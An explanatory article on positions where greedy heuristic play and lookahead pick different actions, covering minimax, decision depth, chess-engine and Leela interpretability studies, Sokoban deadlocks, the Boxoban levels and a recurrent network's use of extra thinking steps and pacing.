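# Positions where greedy heuristics and lookahead recommend different actions

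## What it means for greedy choice and lookahead to disagree

Greedy choice and lookahead are two ways of picking an action in a game, puzzle or other task with several steps. A greedy player rates the situation immediately after each available action and takes the action with the highest rating. A player who uses lookahead works out what could follow over the next few moves and takes the action with the best eventual result. The two methods usually pick the same action, but they disagree when, for example, taking a free pawn would let the opponent force checkmate, or giving up a rook would let the player force it. Such positions are useful for studying neural networks that have learned to play chess or solve puzzles, because these networks come with no description of how they pick their moves. Researchers examine which actions the networks choose in these positions and what happens inside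 them.

### States, actions, policies and heuristics

A state is everything about a situation at one moment that affects what can happen next. In chess, it includes where each piece is, whose turn it is, and a few facts that depend on earlier moves, such as the right to castle. An action changes one state into another. Here, a move means one action by one player, which chess players call a ply or half-move.

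For tasks without chance, *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* (Gehring, Asai and colleagues, 2021) uses a function, written $T(s,a)$ below, that gives the next state after action $a$ in state $s$. A policy maps each state to a probability for each action. A policy network is a neural network that computes such a mapping, and its choice is the action it gives the highest probability.

The true value of a state, $V^*(s)$, is the result that best play obtains from $s$. The true value of an action, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the result of taking $a$ in $s$ and playing best from then on, against an opponent who also plays best if there is one. The right action, $a^*$, is the one with the highest $Q^*$. Nobody can compute these values for most positions in a full game of chess, so players and programs estimate them.

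A heuristic, $h$, estimates how good a state is from its present features, without working out what follows. The simplest chess heuristic counts material, with a pawn worth 1, a knight 3 and a queen 9. *Research Re* (2024) lists mobility, control of the centre, king safety and pawn structure beside material as typical features. For puzzles, a heuristic usually estimates the distance left to the goal, so lower is better. Gehring and colleagues negate this estimate so that higher is better, and the definitions below do the same. The literature uses both conventions. In the glossary of Bertsekas's *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), "value" in reinforcement learning (training by reward) is the opposite of "cost" in control theory.

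### From one move ahead to many

The greedy choice under a heuristic $h$ is the action whose immediate result $h$ rates highest:

$$a_{\text{greedy}} = \arg\max_a \; h(T(s,a))$$

Lookahead of depth $d$ applies the same heuristic further down the line. It generates the states $d$ moves ahead, rates those, and carries the ratings back to the present. With two players the carrying back follows the minimax rule. Wherever the player is to move, the state takes the highest value among its successors; wherever the opponent is to move, it takes the lowest, since the opponent will pick whatever hurts most. Let $V_0(s) = h(s)$. Then

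$$V_d(s) = \max_a V_{d-1}(T(s,a)) \;\text{ on the player's turn,}\quad \min_a V_{d-1}(T(s,a)) \;\text{ on the opponent's,}$$

and the depth-$d$ choice is the action with the highest $V_{d-1}(T(s,a))$. All ratings are from the player's side, and a finished game counts at its actual result. A puzzle has no opponent, so every level takes the maximum. Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta (2012), in *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing*, also treat games in which rewards build up along the way; there the rule adds each move's reward to the value carried back.

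*Giraffe* (2015) traces minimax to John von Neumann in 1928, who considered games small enough to explore to the end, and the use of a heuristic at the cut-off to Norbert Wiener in 1948. The paper gives a short program for depth-limited minimax. At depth 0, the program returns the heuristic's rating of the position. At any other depth, it calls itself on each successor and keeps the best score, flipping the sign of the score at every level so that the same maximising step works for both players.

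At $d = 1$ the depth-$d$ choice is simply the greedy choice. Mirrokni and colleagues accordingly describe short-sighted play as lookahead with a depth of one. Greedy choice and lookahead lie on one scale, and the interesting quantity is how far along it a player must go. The decision depth of a state is the smallest $d$ at which lookahead picks $a^*$ and keeps picking it at every greater depth. A disagreement position is a state in which the greedy choice is worse than the action that deep enough lookahead selects, and the cost of the greedy error is

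$$Q^*(s,a^*) - Q^*(s,a_{\text{greedy}}).$$

The cost is never negative, and it is zero when the greedy choice is right or exactly as good as the right action.

### A tree of three moves

In a made-up game with three moves left, the player chooses A or B, the opponent responds, and the player makes the last move. The table gives the heuristic's rating of every state, and the ratings in the last column are also the true results.

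| Player's action | Rating after it | Opponent's reply | Rating after it | Results of the player's last two options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | A1 | 1 | 2 or 0 |
| A | 3 | A2 | 4 | −5 or −8 |
| B | −1 | B1 | −3 | 9 or −4 |
| B | −1 | B2 | 0 | 12 or 1 |

At depth 1 the player compares 3 with −1 and takes A. Depth 2 adds the opponent's reply. The worse reply for the player is A1 after A, rated 1, and B1 after B, rated −3, so A still leads by four points. Depth 3 adds the player's last move. Reply A1 now allows a result of 2, but A2, which looked harmless at depth 2, allows nothing better than −5, so the opponent will choose A2. After B the player can get at least 9 whatever the opponent replies, so lookahead switches to B. The decision depth is 3, and the greedy error loses the player 9 − (−5) = 14 points.

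A player who looked two moves ahead here still erred, and the values at that depth did not reveal the mistake. The same thing happens in real chess over longer sequences of moves. Regan (2015), in *Depth of Satisficing*, describes a capture by Vladimir Kramnik in the 2008 world championship match against Viswanathan Anand. The chess engine Stockfish 6 rated the capture as bad at low depths and as good from depth 9 to depth 14. At depth 15 the search reached a reply by Anand's knight, and the rating collapsed. Kramnik had stopped calculating at a depth where the capture still looked good. The definition of decision depth requires the right action to stay ranked first at every greater depth because an engine can happen to reject a blunder at a shallow depth without having found the reason it is a blunder.

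Deeper lookahead is also not guaranteed to do better. *Research Re* points out that minimax works poorly when a state's rating is barely related to the ratings of its successors. Lookahead can also hurt a group when several players all use it. For one class of resource-sharing games, Mirrokni and colleagues prove that looking two moves ahead can produce arbitrarily bad joint outcomes, while short-sighted players stay within a constant factor of the best joint outcome.

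### Measuring the disagreement in practice

Outside toy games, the true values can't be computed in practice, so researchers use a strong engine's estimates. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) compute a quantity with exactly the form of the cost above. They use Stockfish 14 to find the best move at depth 1 and the best move at depth 15, then subtract the depth-15 value of the first from the depth-15 value of the second, with values expressed as chances of winning. The measure is zero when both depths select the same move. In one of their examples, the depth-1 move captures a pawn with Black's queen, which takes the queen away from its king and lets White win with an attack that starts with a rook sacrifice. The depth-15 move offers a trade of queens instead, and Black's position holds.

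Across more than 12 million games on the server Lichess, players thought longer where the measure was higher. In games with 600 seconds per player, a rise in the measure from 0 to 0.4 was associated with about 6.7 more seconds per move. Regan reports that even players rated around 2700, near the top of the world list, found the best move only about 30% of the time when its evaluation rose steeply with search depth, compared with about 70% when it rose little.

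An engine's reported depth is an imperfect measure, though. *Chess AI* (2021) explains that Stockfish follows promising lines further and cuts unpromising ones short, so a reported depth of $D$ does not mean that it has examined every line of $D$ moves. A decision depth measured with an engine therefore depends partly on that engine. The reference depth can also be too shallow. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) compares engine ratings of the starting positions of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back row. At depth 10, one position appeared to be worth almost six pawns to the favoured side. None of the three highest-rated positions at that depth stayed in the top three at depth 20 or beyond, and at depth 30 the largest advantage was 0.81 of a pawn. These ratings are of whole positions, not choices between moves, but treating a shallow search as the truth about moves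 carries the same risk.

### Always relative to a heuristic

Whether a position is a disagreement position depends on the heuristic as well as the position itself. Suppose the heuristic in the tree above gave five extra points for an open line towards the opposing king, and that B opens such a line. B's immediate rating would rise from −1 to 4, above A's 3, so the greedy choice would become B. The disagreement would disappear even though the game and its true values had not changed. In the limiting case where the heuristic equals $V^*$, the greedy choice is always right and no state is a disagreement position.

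Whether greedy choice and lookahead disagree also depends on the heuristic in the cases that researchers use most. In chess, a greedy player that counts only material can wrongly reject a sacrifice, while one that also gives weight to an exposed king may not. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a push towards a target can cause a deadlock, a state from which no sequence of moves solves the level. Greedy choice will favour that push if the heuristic measures only distance, but will reject it if the heuristic returns infinity for states it recognises as dead ends, which Gehring and colleagues note that planning heuristics may do.

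A claim that a network "overcame the greedy choice" is incomplete unless it specifies the heuristic. Russek and colleagues used a depth-1 baseline that rates positions with Stockfish's neural network, which takes in far more than a material count and may be closer to strong players' intuitions than to weak players'. When they repeated the analysis with a model trained to imitate lower-rated players instead, stronger players' thinking time still more closely tracked how much value the greedy move would lose.

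### How much a right answer proves

In many ordinary positions, greedy choice and lookahead predict the same move, so a network's choice carries little information about how the network made it. *Playing Chess with Limited Look Ahead* (2020) reports a test on 500 randomly sampled positions in which 83% of the moves chosen by a small engine at depth 5 were as strong as those of Stockfish, a much stronger program, at depth 23. Sometimes the greedy choice is right for reasons that the heuristic does not capture. In an endgame that Russek and colleagues show, depth-1 Stockfish slightly prefers a certain king move, but only a deeper search reveals that every other move lets White's plan through. Making the king move therefore doesn't show whether a player saw the plan.

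A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one account over another, by dividing its probability under the first by its probability under the second. Suppose, using invented figures, that in a disagreement position a network that uses lookahead finds the right move 80% of the time, and a network that follows the greedy choice finds it 5% of the time, through noise. One right answer then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 in favour of lookahead, which should move an observer from odds of one to four against lookahead to four to one in favour. A wrong answer has a ratio of 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21, and cuts the odds to about a fifth of what they were. In an ordinary position, where both networks find the right move 90% of the time, the ratio is 1, so right answers don't change the odds, however many there are.

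The ratio of 16 compares lookahead with only one named heuristic. A network that has learned richer patterns than that heuristic might find the right move 70% of the time without lookahead. Comparing lookahead with this alternative would reduce the ratio to 0.80 / 0.70, or about 1.14.

The factors of 16 from separate right answers can be multiplied only if, under each account, success in one position makes success in the next no more likely. Two right answers would then give 16 × 16 = 256, and ten would give more than a trillion. Positions of the same type don't meet this condition. Suppose a hundred positions all depend on the same pattern, such as a piece offered next to the king that the opponent has to capture. In the extreme case, a network solves all of them or none, depending on whether it learned the pattern in training, so the hundred answers provide only as much evidence as one.

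Collections of test positions do cluster in this way. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept 22,500 that a strong network solves and a weaker one does not. In 83% of the puzzles they kept, the opponent's first reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The share was 47% in the original collection. The set certainly contains far fewer than 22,500 distinct ideas. The strong network's score on these puzzles is also 100% by construction, so it is not evidence of anything. The paper's evidence comes from inside the network.

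### Reading and altering a network

A neural network computes its output in layers, and the intermediate numbers are its activations. Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela), running it without the engine's external search. The network has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could examine one square at one layer.

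A probe is a small model trained to read specific information from a network's activations. Jenner and colleagues trained one to identify the best move two turns ahead (the player's next move after the opponent's reply), and it was right 92% of the time in positions where Leela finds a single best line.

Activation patching measures how much a network's output depends on one activation. The researcher runs the network on a position and on a slightly altered copy, for example with one piece added or removed. She then runs the original again with one activation replaced by its value from the altered copy, and records how the output changes. When Jenner and colleagues patched the activation for the square on which the player's next move would land, the probability Leela assigned to the right first move fell sharply.

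Ablation is a cruder method, in which the researcher sets part of the computation to zero. Leela contains about 1.5 million numbers that control how much information passes from one square to another. Setting a single one of them to zero markedly lowered the probability of the right move in more than a tenth of the puzzles.

These papers report such changes in log odds. A probability $p$ has log odds of $\ln(p/(1-p))$, so 50% corresponds to 0, higher probabilities to positive numbers and lower ones to negative numbers. The patch just described, at layer 10, reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average. A reduction of that size would take a move from 50% to 13%, or from 90% to 58%. Log odds are convenient because a given reduction divides the odds by the same factor, here about 6.5, whatever the starting point.

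These tools support claims of different strength. If a network chooses correctly in a disagreement position, that is evidence against it following the named greedy heuristic, but it doesn't show how the network found the move. If a probe can decode a future move from the network's activations, then the activations contain information about that move, but the network may not use it. The probe may also have computed part of the answer itself, because the best continuation is a function of the board, and a capable enough probe could learn part of that function from activations that merely describe the board. For a fair test, researchers can train the same probe on an untrained network and count only how much better it does on the trained one.

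A causal effect from patching or ablation shows that the output depends on the activation, in the positions tested and for the alteration made. Interpreting the effect requires comparing it with others. In Leela at layer 10, the square of the player's next move had an average effect of 1.88. Excluding that square, the first move's square and the altered square, the largest effect from any square averaged 0.55. Even a gap that large needs careful interpretation, because a square where a piece will soon deliver mate may also matter for reasons visible in the present position, such as being the king's escape square. Dependence on one future move also shows at most that the network followed one line. More evidence is needed to show that it searches, which means generating several possible lines and comparing them before choosing one. Jenner and colleagues claim lookahead only for certain positions,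 and they chose puzzles that they expected to be hard to judge by heuristics alone.

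## Sokoban pushes that cannot be undone

Positions where greedy heuristics and lookahead disagree are simpler in Sokoban than in chess, because Sokoban has no opponent and a single push can make a level unsolvable. The game takes place on a grid of walls and open squares, some of which are targets. The player moves up, down, left or right. A move into a box, called a push, shifts the box one square in the same direction if the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull a box, push two boxes at once, or walk through a box or a wall. A level has as many targets as boxes, any box can fill any target, and the player wins when all the boxes are on targets.

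On open floor, the player can undo a push by walking round to the other side of the box and pushing it back. But to undo a push to the left, the player must stand on the square to the left of the box, so if that square is a wall, the push is permanent. Junghanns and Schaeffer (2001), in *Sokoban*, contrast this with Rubik's Cube and sliding-tile puzzles, where the player can reverse every move. A bad move in those puzzles only wastes time, but in Sokoban it can make the level unsolvable.

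### A level with one box

The level below is a three-by-three grid surrounded by walls. Coordinates are (column, row), with row 1 at the top. An extra wall stands at (1,1), the box starts at (2,2), the player starts at (3,2), and the target is at (1,3). In the drawings, `#` is a wall, `@` is the player, `$` is the box, and `.` is the target.

```
Start       After the     After the
            push left     push down

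#####       #####         #####
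##  #       ##  #         ##  #
# $@#       #$@ #         # @ #
#.  #       #.  #         #.$ #
#####       #####         #####
```

The heuristic is the distance from the box to the target, counted in columns plus rows, with shorter distances rated higher. At the start it is 1 + 1 = 2. A push left puts the box at (1,2), directly above the target, and a push down puts it at (2,3), directly to the right of the target. Both pushes reduce the distance to 1, so they are rated equally. The rating doesn't account for the walls or for where the player would have to stand for the next push. The push left takes one move, since the player is already beside the box. The push down takes three, since the player must first walk round to (2,1). A greedy player who breaks the tie by choosing the push that takes fewer moves goes left.

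That push loses the level. To push a box along a row or column, the player needs the squares on both sides of it in that line to be free, one to stand on and one for the box to move into. At (1,2), the outer wall to the left of the box blocks any push along the row, and the extra wall above it at (1,1) blocks any push along the column. The box is therefore stuck one square above the target.

The line Up, Left, Down, Right, Down, Left solves the level. The first two moves take the player to (2,1), above the box, and Down pushes the box to (2,3). Right and Down take the player to (3,3), and Left pushes the box onto the target. Pushing the box right or up first increases the distance to 3 and also loses, so the downward push is the only one of the four possible first pushes that keeps the level solvable.

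If the player compares single moves instead of pushes, there is no tie to break, because Left reduces the distance to 1 while Up and Down leave it at 2. Lookahead of depth 3 reaches the push down and rates Up equal to Left, and they stay equal through depth 5. At depth 6, the line that starts with Up reaches the target, while every line that starts with Left is still one square short. If each move carries a small penalty to discourage wasted steps, Up remains the best choice at every greater depth. The decision depth is therefore 6 moves, or 2 if only pushes count. If solving the level is worth 1 and failing is worth 0, the greedy error loses the full 1.

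### Why there is no quick test for every deadlock

The deadlock in the 3×3 level is easy to see, but no known efficient test works for every level. *Sokoban is PSPACE-complete* (Culberson, 1997) proves that deciding whether a Sokoban level has a solution is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. An efficient method for all Sokoban levels would give an efficient method for every problem in the class, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

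Culberson's proof turns a Turing machine with a finite tape, a simple mathematical model of a computer, into a Sokoban level that has a solution exactly when the machine halts and accepts its input. The level is built from small devices that use deadlocks to restrict the player's route. In the one-way device, for example, the player can walk from entrance A to exit B as often as necessary and leave the box on its target each time, but walking from B to A would push the box where it could never be returned to its target. Other devices store a symbol of the tape or let two corridors cross. The number of moves in the solution grows in proportion to the length of the input plus the number of steps the machine takes.

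Any state of a level could be the start of another level, so recognising deadlocks in general is as hard as solving Sokoban. The hardness proof concerns levels of unlimited size, though, and a computer can find the deadlocks in a small level by listing all its states.

### Types of deadlock and how solvers detect them

For larger levels, solvers check for particular types of deadlock. The guide to JSoko, a Sokoban program, describes the common types and warns that most deadlocks remain undetected.

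A dead square is one from which a box can never reach a target, even if there are no other boxes. Corners are dead unless they contain a target. The squares along a straight wall between two corners are also dead if none of them is a target, because the player can push a box along the wall but can't get between the box and the wall to push it away. These squares stay dead throughout the level, wherever the player stands, so a solver can find them before the first move. For each target, it starts with a box there and pulls it backwards to every square it could have come from. Any square that can't be reached this way from any target is dead. In the 3×3 level, a box on the target can only have come from (2,3), and before that from (2,2), so the other five of the eight open squares are dead. Junghanns and Schaeffer found that excluding pushes onto dead squares reduced the number of options per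 state by about 20%.

Boxes can also freeze each other. Two boxes side by side against a wall can't move, and neither can four boxes in a square. The level is lost if any box in a frozen group is off target, even if the player didn't just push that box. To detect this, a solver checks whether each box is blocked along both its row and its column, by a wall or by a neighbouring box that is itself frozen. It runs the same test on the neighbour, treating the first box as a wall. Junghanns and Schaeffer's solver, Rolling Stone, also looks up each push in a table before making it. An offline search builds the table by going through the possible arrangements of boxes and walls in a 4×5 region and recording which are deadlocks. The table removed almost another 20% of the options.

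A push can also close off an area from the player. In one of JSoko's examples, the player can still push both boxes at the edge of the closed area, but neither box can reach a target. A freeze test would not detect this because the boxes can still move. JSoko treats the area as a separate small level and checks whether the player can push a box out or push all its boxes onto targets. In another example, the player can push a box out, but doing so closes off another area where the boxes are stuck.

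A level is also lost if the boxes cannot all reach different targets, even if each box can still reach one. This happens, for example, when two boxes can reach only the same target. To detect this, the solver tries to match every box with a different target that it can reach. If no complete matching exists, the state is a deadlock. Rolling Stone looks for the matching with the lowest total distance and also uses that total as its heuristic. In one of Junghanns and Schaeffer's examples with three boxes, the distances from each box to its nearest target add up to 5, while the best matching gives 14, because two boxes have to go to targets further away.

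Rolling Stone measures these distances in pushes, taking into account the walls and the player's position. In another example, a box three squares from its target needs seven pushes, because the player must first push it two squares farther away to get behind it. In the 3×3 level, a heuristic that counts the pushes still needed gives infinity after the push left and 1 after the push down. The greedy choice among pushes is correct with this heuristic, so the start is a disagreement position for the simple distance but not for the push count.

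Other deadlocks involve boxes spread over a wider area. Rolling Stone looks for these with a small separate search, called a pattern search. In the worked example, the player has just pushed a box one square left. The program places that box alone in an otherwise empty copy of the maze and solves it easily, but in the real level another box is in the way, so it adds that box and tries again. The new solution takes the player through a square occupied by a third box, so it adds that one too. After it adds a fourth, no solution exists, which proves that the push created a deadlock. The program then removes boxes one at a time to find which ones matter. Here three are enough to cause the deadlock, and the program rejects any later state that contains the same three. Pattern searches raised the number of levels Rolling Stone could solve from 24 to 48 of the 90 in a standard test collection.

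Looking up a deadlock in a stored table counts as using a heuristic, even though a search produced the table. Lookahead means running a new pattern search during the level. A neural network trained on many levels could learn patterns like those in the table, so avoiding pushing a box into a corner is weak evidence that it looks ahead.

*Towards deadlock free Sokoban*, by Cazenave and Jouandeau, shows how much deadlock patterns can help greedy play. Their greedy search always continues from the state it has found with the shortest total distance to the targets. It can return to earlier states, so unlike a player, it can recover from a bad push. Even so, without deadlock tables it solved only one of 25 levels within a million states, because it kept exploring deadlocks with short distances. Cazenave and Jouandeau then built tables for each maze by working backwards, marking a state as a deadlock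 if every push from it led to a known deadlock. With these tables, the search finished 23 of the 25 levels. It still failed on one level with patterns of up to three boxes, but needed 56,941 states with patterns of up to four and only 623 with patterns of up to eight. The total of 23 is somewhat generous, since the program removed each box as soon as it entered the target area, and Cazenave and Jouandeau acknowledge that this made at least two of the solutions invalid.

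### Filling a target too early

Putting a box on a target is usually a good idea. The solver Rolling Stone applies this idea as a rule in levels whose targets lie together in a room. Before searching, it works out an order in which to fill the targets. When a box reaches the room's entrance, the program pushes it straight to its place and ignores all other options. Junghanns and Schaeffer report that adding this rule raised the number of levels solved from 6 to 17, and that removing it from the finished program reduced the number from 57 to 24.

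Following the rule can lose a level, though. In problem 38 of the test collection, the player has to walk through the target area to reach other parts of the maze, and filling the targets carelessly blocks the way. The boxes in the way are already on targets, so a heuristic that counts filled targets would favour the pushes that lose the level. In a smaller example from JSoko, the player pushes one of two boxes onto a target, where it freezes and blocks the other box's route. The freeze test doesn't catch the mistake, because the frozen box is on a target. In such cases the order of the pushes matters. Potma's *An exponential construction for Sokoban* includes a small puzzle in which the player must push box 2 to the right and walk back before pushing box 1, or box 1 will be in the way.

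In the test collection, traps of this kind tend to come early. Junghanns and Schaeffer measured how highly the program Rolling Stone ranked the correct push at each stage of its solutions. The program favours pushes that continue with the same box or reduce the estimated distance. Its ranking was least reliable near the start and close to perfect after about the first fifth of the solution. Many levels begin with a tangle of boxes that the player can usually free only with pushes that increase the estimated distance. Once the boxes are free, the player can simply push them to their targets. The measurement covers only the 57 levels that the program could solve, so the unsolved levels may contain later traps.

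### The Boxoban levels

Ninety levels are too few to train a neural network, so researchers generate levels by computer. The main collection is Boxoban, which Guez, Mirza and colleagues released at the AI company DeepMind (*boxoban levels*, 2018). Each level is a 10×10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The outermost squares are always walls, so the playable area is at most 8×8. The collection has three tiers of difficulty.

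| Tier | Number of levels | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 900,000 for training, 100,000 for validation, 1,000 for testing | Straight from the level generator |
| Medium | 450,000 for training, 50,000 for validation | New levels that a small agent failed ten times |
| Hard | 3,332 | Medium-type levels that a stronger agent failed ten times |

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues filtered the levels using two agents, both versions of the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that can carry activations over from one move to the next. They trained the agents by reward, without giving them an explicit model of the game. For the medium tier, they used a single-layer version that runs once per move, and they erased its memory before every move. This agent solved around 95% of the unfiltered levels. They then generated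 new levels and kept those it failed to solve in ten attempts. At most about one level in twenty can have passed this filter, so the 500,000 medium levels must have come from roughly ten million or more.

For the hard tier, the researchers used a version with three layers that run three times per move. They trained it on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels until it solved about 85%. They then tested it on a separate medium set and kept the first 3,332 levels it failed to solve in ten attempts.

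In Guez and colleagues' training setup, an agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for each move. The immediate reward therefore favours filling a target as soon as possible, but the larger reward for finishing favours waiting if an early push would block another box.

### Hard for an agent or losing for a greedy player

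The filter selects levels that particular agents fail, and a greedy player would not necessarily fail the same ones. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, write that the hard levels "can't be solved greedily", but they don't name a greedy rule or test one on the levels. The claim is plausible for many of them. In some hard levels, the DRC fails because it pushes the first box onto a target too early. But an agent can also fail without making a greedy error, by running out of time, since each attempt ends after 120 moves. The agent used for the medium tier also had no memory, so it couldn't carry a plan from one move to the next and might have gone back and forth between two equally good routes.

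Which levels fall in each tier also depends on the agents used for filtering. Guez and colleagues trained a different DRC, with nine layers that run once per move, on the medium levels. It solved 80% of the hard tier, even though the filtering agent had failed each of those levels ten times.

The filter also discards many positions where the greedy heuristic and lookahead disagree. A trained agent would probably solve the 3×3 level every time because it had learned to keep boxes out of corners, so the filter would reject any level whose only trap was a corner. The unfiltered tier probably contains many such traps. They are useful for checking whether a network follows the simple distance heuristic, but less useful for separating lookahead from learned patterns. The hard tier may be better for this, because the filter has removed most of the traps that a well-trained agent recognises. The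 remaining levels are still a mixture of greedy traps, long solutions and layouts that one network happened to fail on.

A direct test would apply a stated greedy rule to Boxoban levels, which are small enough to make this practical. Four boxes on 64 squares have at most 635,376 arrangements, and the player can stand on any of the remaining 60 squares, giving about 38 million states. Interior walls reduce the number further. A computer can list all the states, work backwards from the solved ones, and mark every state from which the level is still solvable. Unlike in chess, researchers would then know the exact value of every state. They could follow the greedy rule from the start of each level and record the first push, if any, that turns a solvable state into a deadlock. This would show which levels the rule fails, which box it pushes wrongly, and how many moves ahead a player would have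 had to look to avoid the error. Building small levels by hand with a known trap would take less work, and researchers have done this in experiments that alter an agent's plans.

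## A Sokoban agent given time to think before its first push

A bad push can make a Sokoban level unsolvable, so an agent that computes for longer before its first push might solve levels it would otherwise fail. Guez and colleagues tested this on the DRC, the recurrent network they had used to filter the Boxoban levels. When they held the trained agent still for the first few steps of each level, it solved more levels. Taufeeque and colleagues later trained their own copy of the network, repeated the test, and examined which mistakes the extra steps prevented.

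### The network and its rewards

The DRC keeps a set of numbers, its memory, for each square of the board. Most of these experiments use DRC(3,3), which has three layers and runs through them three times per move. Each run is called a tick. Each layer updates a square's memory using the image of the board, the output of the layer before it, and the memory of that square and its eight neighbours. The top layer's output feeds into the bottom layer at the next tick, so the network makes nine updates in sequence before each action. A shortcut also passes averages and maximum values from the whole board to every square. After the third tick, a final block turns the top layer's output into a probability for each of the four moves.

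The memory carries over from one move to the next, so the network can continue a computation it began several moves earlier. The copy Taufeeque and colleagues trained has 1.29 million parameters. After about two billion moves of training on the unfiltered levels, it solved 99.3% of the unfiltered test levels and 76.6% of the medium ones.

They kept the rewards that Guez and colleagues used, including 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box pushed onto a target, but raised the penalty for each move tenfold, to 0.1 points. Training multiplies rewards by 0.97 for each step of delay. The median solution to a training level takes 30 moves, so at the start of such a level the 10 points for finishing are worth $10 \times 0.97^{30} \approx 4.0$.

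Suppose two solutions take equally long, but one puts the first box on a target at move 4 and the other at move 8. The point for that box is worth 0.89 in the first solution and 0.78 in the second, a difference of about 0.10. Counting only the reward for finishing, the early placement increases the expected reward if it raises the risk of losing the level by less than 0.10 / 4.0, or 2.5 percentage points. Over a whole level, then, careless placements reduce the expected reward. But the agent receives the point for a box within a few moves, while it can judge its chance of earning the 10 points only by working out much of the remaining solution. Until it has done so, the early point favours the greedy move chosen by a heuristic that counts filled targets.

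### Extra steps before the first move

Guez and colleagues tested five networks trained on the unfiltered levels on the same 5,000 medium levels. For up to ten steps at the start of each level, they replaced the agent's action with one that did nothing, while the network kept receiving the same image and updating its memory. The solve rate rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory is a single list of numbers with no grid, did not improve.

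They treated this gain as one of three behavioural signs of planning, along with handling new layouts and learning from few levels. They deliberately chose a behavioural definition, asking whether a network that imitated a planning program almost perfectly should be excluded because of how it works inside. Their test therefore shows that the DRC makes good use of more computation, but leaves open whether that computation is lookahead.

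In the replication, six thinking steps raised the solve rate on medium levels by 4.7%. If that means percentage points, as seems likely, the extra steps let the network solve about one in five of the levels it would otherwise have failed. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) attributes the same 4.7% to showing the network the first image ten times, but mentions the figure only as background. Six is the better-supported number because the replication paper reports the test itself.

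Most of the benefit from the forced thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million moves of training. After about 200 million moves, the benefit held steady on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network had become better at taking extra thinking time on medium levels without being forced to, so the forced steps helped less.

### Placing the first box too early

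To see what the extra steps changed, Taufeeque and colleagues looked at the levels that the network solved with six thinking steps but not without any. In these levels, the agent without thinking steps put its first box on a target about four steps too early, and much earlier than its average across all levels. With six thinking steps, it no longer made this mistake.

The two runs use the same weights and start from the same image, so the difference must come from the additional updates. An agent can lose a level in many ways, such as running out of time or pushing a box into a corner near the end. If the extra steps only made a noisy network steadier, there would be no particular reason for the failed runs to place the first box early. A network that follows the greedy choice until it has computed something better would produce this pattern. Selecting the levels by whether the agent solved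 them guarantees the improvement in that group but not the early placement.

This result is an average, so it does not show that the early placement caused each failure. In one of the paper's case studies, the agent without thinking steps first pushes box C one square to the right, then tries to push box A to its target and blocks the way for box B. With six thinking steps, it puts A on its target first, which leaves room for B, and then finishes the level. In another case study, the agent solves the level either way, but it takes longer after thinking because it places box B first and has to go back for A.

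DRC(1,1) is a smaller network with one layer that runs once per move. In the levels it solved, thinking steps led it to place the first three boxes later and the fourth one earlier, giving up early points but finishing sooner. This is what we would expect if lookahead overruled a heuristic that counts filled targets, but a learned rule about which boxes to leave until last could have the same effect.

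### Walking in circles

The trained DRC sometimes gains extra time on its own by walking in a loop back to where it started without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points with every move. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and counted 13,702 such cycles on the medium levels, most starting within the first five moves. They argue that training rewards pacing because it gives the network time to improve its plan before making a push it can't undo.

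To test this, they used a probe that predicts the directions of future box pushes from the network's memory. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of predicted pushes that happen and the share of actual pushes that the probe predicts. Plans usually improve as a level goes on, so they compared each step in a cycle with a step outside any cycle at the same point in another episode. The table gives the results for the hard levels.

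| Measure | In cycles | Outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| F1 at the start of the cycle, or at the matched step | 51% | 68% |
| Average rise in F1 per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Squares added to the plan per step | 2.03 | 1.37 |

The agent paces when its plan is poor, and the plan then improves faster than usual. The faster improvement is weak evidence by itself, because a plan that starts at 51% has more room to improve than one that starts at 68%.

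Changing how long the agent has to think is a better test. Making it think for six steps before its first move removed about 75% of the cycles in the first five moves. In another test, when the agent was about to start a cycle, the researchers made it stand still for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, for at least 30 moves, it then followed the path it would have taken after the cycle. Walking in a circle therefore seems to have little effect beyond that of standing still.

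In a third test, they retrained the network with an extra action that does nothing. The penalty for a move was still 0.1 points, while the penalty for standing still was between 0.05 and 0.1, depending on the run. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often the agent did it, while the total number of steps spent in cycles or standing still stayed roughly constant, as expected if the agent needs a certain amount of time and takes it in whichever way is penalized least. However, the solve rate fell from 70% to 60%. This drop is about twice the gain from thinking steps, so the retrained networks may differ in other ways too, although Taufeeque and colleagues describe the performance as similar.

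They call most of the cycles deliberate, but the network's memory barely shows whether the agent is in one. A probe for this reached an F1 of 31%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. The agent may cycle without making a separate decision to wait. If no planned push is yet strong enough to determine the next action, the agent may wander until one is, and training would keep this habit because it prevents serious mistakes. That would also explain why forced thinking steps remove most of the cycles, since the plan would be ready before the agent could start to wander.

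### Lookahead or slow spread of information

The time information takes to spread through the network is unlikely alone to explain why six more steps help. Each layer update can carry information one square in any direction, including diagonally, so the nine updates before an action can carry it nine squares. The playable area is at most 8×8, and the shortcut reaches the whole board, so the locations of walls, boxes and targets can reach every square within a single move.

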